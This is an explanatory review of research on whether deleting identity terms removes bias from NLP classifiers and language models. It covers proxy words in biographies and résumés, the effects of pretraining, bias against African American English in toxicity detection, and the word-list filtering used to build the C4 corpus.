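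Clues like "tennis" can be specific to one dataset. Field and Tsvetkov tested a basic classifier on comments to public figures who were not in its training data. It identified the recipient's gender correctly for 63.8% of the comments, about the same as always answering "woman", which would have been correct for 64.1%.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, found proxies that do carry over to new people. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography began with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed this sentence and trained classifiers to guess the occupation from the rest, a task that recruiters might want to automate.

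Each classifier was trained twice, once on the full text and once with the person's first name and these words removed: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

To measure how much information about gender was left, the team trained further classifiers to predict gender from the shortened biographies. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so that a classifier could not succeed just by assuming, for example, that nurses were women. A bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining words therefore still revealed gender among people with the same job, though only weakly.

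The occupation classifiers were less accurate for people whose gender was in the minority in their occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured this with the true positive rate gap, the share of women in an occupation who are classified correctly minus the same share for men. With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those classified correctly. If a second classifier with the same true positive rates screened that group, women's share would fall to about 9%.

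Word removal made these gaps smaller and left overall accuracy about the same. The gaps still followed the gender balance of each occupation, however. This table shows the correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women, where 0 would mean no linear relationship:

| Classifier | Full text | After word removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
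| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The figures show that after word removal, the classifiers still tended to do worse on women in male-dominated occupations and on men in female-dominated ones. The correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, so it would be the same if every gap halved.

The team then looked for the words that the models used in place of the pronouns. The neural network gives each word an attention weight, which roughly indicates how much the word contributes to the prediction. The gender classifier gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier gave "women" more weight in every occupation when it was trained on texts without pronouns.

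Two of these five words are identity terms that a longer list would catch, and "female" is another. "Husband" and "mother" are harder to classify, and there are many more candidates. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in the biographies by its correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words was not feasible. They compare word removal to the curtain that orchestras use to hide musicians at auditions. The sound of a musician's shoes can still reveal gender, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask musicians to take their shoes off.

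### Deleting more words

One response is to keep deleting words until nothing useful remains. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) tries this on the same biographies.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict occupations. Such a model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and a final layer calculates the answer from them. The team then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict gender from those numbers alone. The probe was right 90.7% of the time with the original biographies and 68.8% with the scrubbed ones. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the test data had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Removing words therefore eliminated a little over half of the probe's advantage over guessing.

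To find the source of the rest, the team trained a bag-of-words classifier to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies, deleted the ten words that most strongly predicted each gender, and repeated the process. Each round exposed new predictive words, including "husband", "children", "reading", "Spanish" and "love" for women, and "chief", "computer", "sports", "theory" and "software" for men.

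"Husband" should not have been among the remaining words, because the paper lists it as one that scrubbing removes. The team probably used the shorter list of De-Arteaga and colleagues. But a shorter list doesn't explain "reading" or "theory", which nobody would put on a list of gendered words.

Some of these words reflect differences between occupations, since more men than women are software engineers. Orgad and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with nurses only. "Midwife", "book" and "faculty" pointed to women, while "emergency", "forces" and "president" pointed to men. Men and women in the same profession may specialise in different things or describe similar work differently. Either way, deleting the words would also remove information about what kind of nurse someone is.

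The experiment also shows that the amount of gender information in a model does not determine how biased its answers are. The team compared word removal with subsampling, which discards biographies until each occupation has as many men as women. In this table, bias is the sum of the true positive rate gaps across all occupations, and the last column gives the correlation between those gaps and the percentage of women. Compression measures how easily a probe can extract gender.

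| Training data | Compression | Sum of gaps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 0.76 |
| Word removal | 1.70 | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 1.60 | 0.32 |

Word removal hid much more of the gender information than subsampling did, but subsampling reduced the bias more. Orgad and colleagues explain that subsampling breaks the link between gender and occupation in the training data. The classifier can still detect that a biography is about a woman, but that no longer helps it predict her occupation. Word removal leaves the link in place, so any remaining clue to gender still helps the classifier predict occupation.

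Subsampling also had a weakness. When the team kept the fine-tuned model but retrained its final layer on the original data, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70 for subsampling, compared with 0.70 to 0.71 for word removal. Subsampling had left gender information in the model, and this became harmful again once using it improved predictions on the training data. The same could happen when developers reuse a treated model for another task.

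### What pretraining adds

Proxy words are a bigger problem for pretrained models, which have learned a lot about identity terms before they see any labelled examples. Panda and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words from the words around them. If "Muslim" is hidden in the sentence "The Muslim families met at the mosque", the model learns that "mosque" makes it likely, and it learns the reverse if "mosque" is hidden. After millions of sentences, the model's internal representations of the two words have a lot in common.

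Fine-tuning starts from these representations. Suppose a developer deletes "Muslim" from the labelled comments but leaves "mosque", which appears mostly in abusive ones. The classifier learns to treat "mosque" as evidence of abuse. Because it already represents the two words similarly, it may then treat "Muslim" as evidence of abuse too, even though the labelled comments no longer contain that word. A model that starts with random weights does not begin with this similarity.

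An early sign of this appeared in the biography experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the neural network they had trained without pronouns and gave it biographies that still contained them. Although "she" never appeared in its training texts, this network gave the word much more weight than the network trained on full biographies did. The team attributes this to the network's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word. Other researchers had computed these vectors from general web text.

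Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the effect of pretraining directly. They trained RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments, starting from either pretrained or random weights. For each version, they compared training on the original comments with training on comments scrubbed of 50 identity terms. They measured bias as the logarithm of the ratio of each term's false positive rate to the overall rate.

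With the pretrained model, scrubbing every mention left the pattern of bias almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.93 between the 50 terms' biases before and after. With random starting weights, the correlation was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, and the average bias was close to zero. The team concludes that scrubbing works only without pretraining. Their pretrained classifier labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, which illustrates what the model had already learned in pretraining.

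Removing identity terms works best when the model starts from random weights. Even then, a few remaining mentions of a term like "gay" were enough to produce the same biases as in the pretrained model, so an incomplete word list would fail.

There are three reasons for caution about this result. First, the paper describes scrubbing in two ways, as removing comments that mention a term and as removing the mentions themselves. The experiment may therefore have tested deleting whole comments rather than words, although the labelled data would lack the terms either way.

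The correlation of 0.93 is also weak evidence about the level of bias, for the same reason as in the biography experiment. In the team's own statistical analysis of pretrained models, a 10% reduction in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% fall in its false positive rate. So scrubbing may have helped the pretrained model somewhat without changing which terms fared worst.

Giving up pretraining is not a practical way to make word removal work, because the model without pretraining was a poor classifier. Before scrubbing, its accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model. If those figures refer to ordinary Wikipedia comments, about 90% of which are harmless, a program that flagged nothing would have been more accurate than the model without pretraining.

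However, Steed and colleagues estimated that pretraining explained less of the variation in bias in these experiments than the labelled data did. A large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with a term went with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, while a 10% increase in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic in the labelled data went with a 6.3% higher rate. Pretraining seems to matter mostly because it lets a model recover associations that a developer has tried to delete. Ghosh and colleagues suspected that this was why masking failed to reduce bias in DistilBERT.

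Steed and colleagues also balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the biography data, and found that this hardly changed the pattern of bias. Orgad and colleagues found a large improvement from balancing the same data with the same kind of model. One difference is that Steed and colleagues started from biographies without pronouns, which gave the classifier less gender information to rely on. They also trained for three passes through the data, while Orgad and colleagues trained for ten. Neither paper shows which difference was decisive.

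### Masking proxy words as well

If proxies undo the effect of word removal, a developer can try to remove them too, as Panda and colleagues do with D-BIAS. They compute PMI between each identity term and every other word in the labelled data, with their correction for rare combinations. The score is 1 if the two words always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never occur together. D-BIAS masks the identity terms and every word whose score with at least one of them reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of texts, then fine-tuned BERT on the masked data.

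They compared this with masking only the identity terms and with masking 30% of all words at random. Random masking shows how much of the benefit comes from giving the model less text. In the table, the false positive rates are averages across identity terms. The gap for biographies is the root mean square of the true positive rate gaps across the 28 occupations.

| Masked words | False positives, templates | False positives, real comments | Gap, biographies |
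|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31% | 3.55% | 0.145 |
| Identity terms | 7.69% | 3.44% | 0.103 |
| Random 30% | 7.72% | 4.87% | 0.110 |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.81% | 1.69% | 0.088 |

In toxicity classification, masking only the identity terms had almost no effect, while masking the proxies as well cut false positives by more than half. The change was greatest for the terms with the worst bias. The untreated classifier flagged practically every harmless template sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual", and masking the identity terms alone did not lower these rates. With D-BIAS, the rate for "homosexual" fell to about 30%. The paper gives both 18% and 38% for "gay", and either figure is a fall of more than 60%.

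These results conflict with those of Ramponi and Tonelli, who found that masking identity terms in the training data lowered false positives in all 16 of their combinations. Template sentences explain part of the difference. They contain little besides the identity term, so a pretrained model's existing associations have more influence than in a full post. But masking also made little difference on real Wikipedia comments, where the untreated classifier was only mildly biased and so had less room for improvement than on Gab or Twitter posts.

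The biography results are harder to interpret. Panda and colleagues write that they used the scrubbed version of the data, which replaces each name and pronoun with an underscore. If every row used that version, the untreated model had no pronouns to learn from, and masking them could hardly have cut the gap from 0.145 to 0.103. The untreated row therefore probably comes from full biographies, but the paper does not say so. In that case, the drop from 0.103 to 0.088 isolates the benefit of masking proxies.

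Random masking reduced the gap to 0.110, nearly as far as masking the pronouns. It hides some pronouns and some proxies by chance, and it makes the classifier rely less on any single word. Part of the improvement from D-BIAS may have the same explanation, but D-BIAS reduced the gap further, to 0.088, which suggests that choosing words by their link to gender also helps. The largest gaps shrank most. The gap fell from about 36 to 12 percentage points for fashion models and from about 21 to 9.5 for pastors.

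Along with the improvement, accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.0% to 84.4%, whereas masking only the pronouns left it at 85.9%. On real comments with identity terms, average accuracy fell by 0.9 points even though false positives also fell, so the classifier must have missed more toxic comments.

The proxies with the highest scores for "gay" include "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several slurs. D-BIAS hides all of them, although slurs are among the best evidence of toxicity. The top words for "jewish" include "judaism" and "hebrew", but also "tautological" and "long-bearded", which look accidental. Such words can score highly after appearing in only a few comments, despite the correction.

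Panda and colleagues also point out that their method misses phrases that reveal identity only as a whole, because it examines words one at a time. They add that it can miss words people use instead of an identity term, because it looks for words that occur beside one. If a forum's members always wrote a coded word in place of "Jewish", the program would have no co-occurrences with "Jewish" to count.

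### When a proxy is also evidence

Any method that deletes proxies has to deal with words that both reveal identity and are relevant to the task. An invented example shows how these differ from words that reveal only identity. Suppose there are 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women, and 1,000 surgeons, 200 of them women. "Husband" appears in 10% of women's biographies and 1% of men's, regardless of job, while "transplant" appears in 2% of nurses' biographies and 20% of surgeons', regardless of gender.

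"Husband" then appears in 91 nurses' biographies and 28 surgeons'. A classifier that predicts "nurse" whenever the word appears is right 76% of the time. But "husband" is equally common in both jobs among women, and also among men. The word helps only because it reveals gender, and using it makes the classifier miss female surgeons.

"Transplant" reveals gender too. It appears in 18% of the men's biographies and about 5% of the women's, because most of the surgeons are men. But it is ten times as common in female surgeons' biographies as in female nurses'. Deleting it would make the classifier worse at recognising surgeons of either gender.

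The useful check is whether a word still helps to predict the right answer among people of the same group. PMI with an identity term does not measure this, because it ignores the task. This is one reason why masking words by PMI reduces accuracy. For example, Panda and colleagues found that "software" and "computers" occur more often in men's biographies, but a program needs such words to recognise a software engineer.

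Real words are rarely as easy to separate as "husband" and "transplant" are in the example. "Women" in a doctor's biography may refer to a medical speciality, a professional association or the doctor herself. In a comment, "homophobia" indicates the subject but is little help in judging whether the writer is abusive, while an anti-gay slur is evidence of both. A developer would have to judge thousands of such words, and many would need different treatment in different sentences.

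Field and Tsvetkov show that the right way to treat a word can depend on the text it replies to. They want to find comments that people would not have written to someone of a different gender. "UR hot!" is a normal reply to a post that asks "Do I look ok?", but suggests bias if the post said only "I love tennis!". If women ask about their looks more often than men, a classifier will learn that "hot" indicates a woman without learning anything about bias. They therefore pair posts by men with posts by women when the content of both is about equally typical of women, and discard the rest.

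The check also depends on correct labels. A person who calls herself a surgeon almost certainly is one, but a label such as "hired" records somebody's decision, which may have been unfair. If an employer used to reject applicants who mentioned a women's club, the word "women's" would accurately predict rejection even among female applicants, so it would pass the check.

### Anonymized job applications

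Amazon met this problem with a program for screening job applicants. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit et al., 2026) recounts that the company trained the program on past hiring data that reflected a mostly male workforce. The program learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among women, and Amazon abandoned it after finding that it disadvantaged women. Employers cannot delete applicants' experience the way they can delete names, because they need to assess it.

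Employers who want to avoid such bias often remove names, gender and nationality from applications. Several studies from 2026 test whether language models can still work out who the applicants are. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The qualifications stayed the same, and no version contained a name.

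The models the team tested identified ethnicity with an F1 of at least 0.925 and gender with an F1 of at least 0.911. Removing the details step by step from the résumés given to one model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed where the information came from:

| Details in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
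| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A single strong proxy was enough to identify ethnicity, while gender became clear only as weaker clues accumulated, as in the arithmetic with three words. The details were deliberately stereotyped, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so identity would usually be harder to infer from real résumés.

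The added details also affected screening results. In one test, 18 models compared each version with the same résumé without the added section. The win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men ranked highest most often, while those with details typical of Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest.

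Some of the details could be relevant to the job. For example, membership of a robotics club, which the team included among the details typical of men, may indicate technical ability. But relevance probably does not explain the whole difference. The groups ranked similarly for male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When résumés differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

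Since languages revealed so much, an employer might delete that field. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their experiment could not show what the other details revealed about ethnicity on their own. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) filled this gap with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. The résumés differed only in a section on community involvement, activities and interests, which contained clues to five ethnic or cultural backgrounds.

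Nine models named the intended background for 75.7% of the résumés that contained clues to it. They were always right when the clues were most explicit. The faintest clues are more like what would remain after applying a thorough word list, and with those the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. The lowest rate is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five groups because models could also answer that they could not tell.

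Chen and Xiao found no sign that the models used this information against applicants. When the models scored each résumé from 0 to 100, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points. This is only weak evidence of fairness. Most models shortlisted every applicant, so the shortlists could not have revealed any bias.

Chen and Xiao also show that a badly designed test can make models look biased. When they made the models choose between two résumés, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times that of the Anglo group. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Forced choice does not explain the differences in the Singapore study, which allowed ties and presented each pair in both orders. The two studies used different models, jobs and clues, so they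 don't establish how often a model that can infer ethnicity will act on it.

Deleting the whole section on activities and interests would remove these clues, but an employer who deleted it only from résumés where it revealed the applicant's identity would put those applicants at a disadvantage. When forced to choose between two otherwise identical résumés, the models tended to pick the one with such a section.

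Proxies can also come from a language model that writes an applicant's résumé. Leininger and colleagues asked several language models to write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles. They paired each profile with 40 names, male or female and German or Turkish, and kept the rest of the profile the same. They then deleted the names and personal details from the résumés and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater".

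Simple classifiers could still reliably tell the résumés written for men from those written for women, because the language models had used different words for each, even where the words were formally neutral and equivalent in meaning. Word choice differed much less between Turkish and German names. Because the qualifications were identical, these differences contained no information about the applicant's suitability. But nobody reading one of the résumés would notice them, and no list of identity terms would include the words involved.

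## Dialect as a sign of identity without identity words

Grammar, spelling and word choice can reveal a writer's group even when a text contains no identity terms. The best-studied example is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. Many African Americans use it only in some settings or not at all, and some of its speakers are not African American.

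The grammatical examples below come from Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*:

| Feature | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| "Be" for habits | he be working out | he works out regularly |
| No "is" or "are" | They walking too fast | They are walking too fast |
| Several negatives | He don't want no teacher yelling at him | He doesn't want a teacher yelling at him |
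| No possessive ending | Somebody car was parked out there | Somebody's car was parked out there |
| Contracted forms | I'm tryna sleep | I'm trying to sleep |

Removing listed identity terms would leave all of these sentences unchanged. A list of dialect markers would not work well either. Deleting "be" from "he be working out" leaves "he working out", which is also AAE but means he is doing it now. In other cases the sign of the dialect is a missing word or ending, which a program cannot delete.

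### Harmless tweets marked as offensive

The best-known evidence that toxicity classifiers penalise African American English (AAE) comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The paper reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In AAE the second sentence can mean the same as the first, with no insult intended.

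The team then examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of 24,783 and the other of 99,996. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data to link words to areas with different racial compositions. In both sets, tweets that looked like AAE were more likely to carry a toxic label. The correlation between estimated AAE and the label was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.36 for "abusive" in the larger.

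Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the pattern. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in the English typical of white users. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in the two groups as abusive. Overall accuracy did not show this gap. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of the others, probably because so many AAE tweets in its data were labeled "offensive" that it could score well by almost always choosing that label.

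Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This gap is smaller than the gap between dialects, as expected, since not every Black author writes in AAE. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that Black and white authors are equally likely to write something offensive.

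The problem also appears in other datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all the classifiers flagged AAE more often. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular toxicity model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE as for Standard American English, and its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

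### The part played by annotators

Some of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the group that saw the dialect and 30.1% for the group that saw the likely race.

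This shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer. But workers in the second and third groups were also told that certain words are harmless in AAE, including "-ass" as a suffix and a reclaimed form of the n-word, so some of the drop may come from workers following these instructions. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

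The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Biased labels also distort the tests. If annotators wrongly label a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier gives it the same label, the test counts this as correct. The actual false positive rate for AAE could therefore be higher than 46.3%. Removing words cannot correct these errors, because it changes the text but not the label.

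### Changing the training or changing the labels

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to reduce both word-level and dialect bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two datasets Sap's team used.

One method trains two models together. The first uses only the suspected source of bias, such as counts of swear words or the estimated dialect. The second uses the whole tweet, and because repeating the first model's predictions does little to reduce the training error, it tends to learn from other evidence. The first model is then discarded. Other methods keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, and another method keeps the tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa to learn.

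The two-model method cut the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but it also lowered F1 on all tweets from 92.3% to 85.6%. False positives on tweets with harmless identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, perhaps because the classifier began to put more weight on those terms.

Dialect bias was harder to reduce, so the team tried correcting the labels instead. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in the English typical of white users. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the team changed its label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. The table shows the false positive rate on AAE tweets, then the share flagged in a separate sample of 12,000 tweets from the survey participants.

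| Training data or method | False positives, AAE | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Two models, dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

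Relabelling gave the best result on both tests and lowered F1 by less than a point. The differences are small, though. If Black participants wrote about as many tweets each as the others, the sample contained roughly 1,100 of their tweets, and the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets.

The procedure only changed labels on AAE tweets from toxic to harmless, so some improvement was also to be expected, whether or not the new labels were right. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and strongly advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend having people write the translations and using annotators who speak the dialect.

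GPT-3 also changed more than the grammar. The paper prints three tweets whose labels changed, and GPT-3 had removed a swear word or the reclaimed n-word from each. For example, it rewrote "Retweet if you fuck with this" as "Retweet if you like this". The experiment therefore cannot show whether the classifier reacted to the dialect's grammar or to a few of its words.

### Swear words or grammar

Harris and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They trained BERT classifiers on the datasets Sap's team had used and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very probably in AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the reclaimed n-word.

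| Classifier and label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, "offensive" | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Smaller dataset, "hate" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Larger dataset, "abusive" | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Larger dataset, "hate" | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Grammar seemed to matter much less. The team searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "we was", "he be", "ain't" and "can't nobody". The first classifier marked 28.5% of all the tweets as offensive. Among tweets with these kinds of grammar, the share ranged from 25.4% to 28.7%, depending on the kind.

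The result for swear words is convincing because the rest of each tweet stayed the same. It doesn't show how many of the original flags were mistakes, because nobody had labelled the tweets. Swear words also explain only part of the flagging. After the change, the two classifiers still flagged 66% and 57% of the reworded tweets in at least one category, compared with 29% and 25% of the full 50,000. One reason is that the replacement was imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, it removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%.

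The grammar result is weaker because the test compares AAE tweets that contain certain phrases with AAE tweets in general, which have many other dialect features. If a classifier penalised all AAE equally, this test would find no difference. Harris and colleagues say that future work should compare the same content in AAE and Standard American English grammar. The sample for the fourth kind of grammar, which includes multiple negatives, was also small, at 138 tweets.

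Sap and colleagues had found that hardly any single word could explain the link between AAE and toxic labels. For each word, they dropped all tweets containing it and measured the correlation again. Almost all the correlations changed little. The exception was the label "hateful" in the larger dataset, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they dropped tweets containing the reclaimed n-word. This is compatible with the result of Harris and colleagues, who replaced many words at once, because several common words can each contribute a little to the correlation, and leaving out any one of them then has almost no effect.

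These findings matter more for lists of offensive words than for lists of identity terms. A list that contains "ass" matches harmless AAE sentences as well as insults, so any system that relies on it will flag AAE more often. This is also a concern when developers use such lists to filter pretraining text. Removing the listed words before classification would protect many AAE speakers from false positives, but the classifier would probably miss more real abuse.

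Who wrote the list also matters. Harris and colleagues started with the swear words in LIWC2007, a standard text-analysis dictionary whose makers had used texts from five English-speaking countries. The dictionary lacked many swear words common in African American English and included many that speakers of the dialect rarely use, so the team had to add many from the tweets.

### Language models that judge speakers by dialect

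General language models can react to dialect even when nobody asks them about toxicity. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. A model reads a tweet in AAE or Standard American English and completes a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be". For each possible adjective w, the researchers compare the probabilities:

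score(w) = average of log [ P(w after the AAE text) / P(w after the standard text) ]

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model links "lazy" with AAE.

The older models linked AAE most strongly with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The team also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models returned convictions in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they returned death sentences in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with Standard American English. The results show that dialect alone could change a model's decision, although no court decides cases this way.

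Grammar and spelling did matter in this study. Each of the eight features the team examined, including habitual "be" and the spelling "-in" for "-ing", evoked negative stereotypes without swear words. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to any departure from standard English. These results do not contradict those of Harris and colleagues, who studied whether classifiers labelled a text abusive, not what a model assumed about its writer.

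When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the models trained with human feedback, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave only positive descriptions. This training improved what the models said about the group when it was named, but had no clear effect on how they judged its dialect. A test that relies on identity terms would have missed the bias against the dialect.

Later models still react to dialect, though the size of the effect varies. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina et al., 2026) had three models choose whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" for 14 of 15 AAE sentences and 8 of 15 standard ones, while Phi-4 Mini chose it for two of each. The test was very small, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. For instance, "I am exhausted"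 became "I be tired as hell".

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused 2,019 pairs of tweets with matched meanings from Hofmann's team. Three models rated each tweet for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and the AAE versions got worse ratings on average. The gap generally grew when both versions were in the same prompt, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, although some other versions of Llama did not show this increase. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompt widened the gap further for two of the models. Word removal could delete those names, but the models rated the AAE versions worse even without them.

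*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides the comparison missing from the grammar test by Harris and colleagues. It pairs 17,479 real AAE tweets with standard versions written by a language model, then compares the probabilities that six other models assign to the AAE and standard continuations. All six gave Standard American English the higher probability, even after an AAE opening. The difference was largest in tweets with multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody". The phrases came from an adapted version of Harris's list. But a preference for standard wording may only reflect how common it is in training data, and is not in itself a negative judgement.

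The same study had the models classify each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. For four models, the answer changed with the dialect in 13% to 21% of the pairs that passed a check on translation quality. For the other two, it changed in more than 40%, but these models also often changed their answer between two AAE versions of the same tweet, so much of that difference may not be due to dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that models also tend to give simpler answers to questions in AAE.

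Sometimes the identity term causes the worse treatment, rather than the dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two models refused requests more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused when the request contained invented AAE phrasing. Deleting "Black" from those requests would probably have prevented some refusals. Removing the word would not have changed Claude Haiku's choice of "janitor", because nothing in that prompt mentioned race.

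## Offensive-word lists applied to language model training data

Developers who filter pretraining text with a list of offensive words usually use instance deletion, which drops a whole web page if it contains a single listed word. A web page can run to thousands of words, while a comment in a toxicity dataset is usually a few sentences long, so deleting a page can remove much more harmless text than deleting a comment.

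Longer pages are also more likely to contain a match. If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a listed word, a page of n words has a probability of 1 − 0.9999ⁿ of containing at least one. That is about 4% for a page of 400 words and 33% for a page of 4,000, even if the language on both is equally mild.

### From search suggestions to C4

The best-known list of this kind is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock photo company Shutterstock says it used to filter its search autocomplete and recommendations. Shutterstock chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the choice subjective and invites anyone to add words. The lists cover 27 languages, including Klingon.

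The test makes sense for autocomplete. The English list contains "sex", and a search box that never suggests the word does little harm, because users can still type it. Using the same entry to filter a language model's training data does much more damage, because it removes pages about sex education and sex discrimination along with pornography.

Shutterstock's list became important in AI research through *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's language model T5. T5 was trained on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which its developers made by filtering Common Crawl's public copy of the web. They dropped every page that contained any word on the list, as well as pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with curly brackets (a sign of computer code) and pages that a program was less than 99% sure were in English.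 In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) name two large DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, among those later trained on C4.

Other developers chose masking. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) describes PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. Its makers used placeholders to replace words on a list of discriminatory terms from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator. Instance deletion would probably have been impractical because a whole book is likely to contain at least one listed word.

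### What the list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of C4's word list by comparing C4 with a version made without the list. In the paper, tokens are words and punctuation marks.

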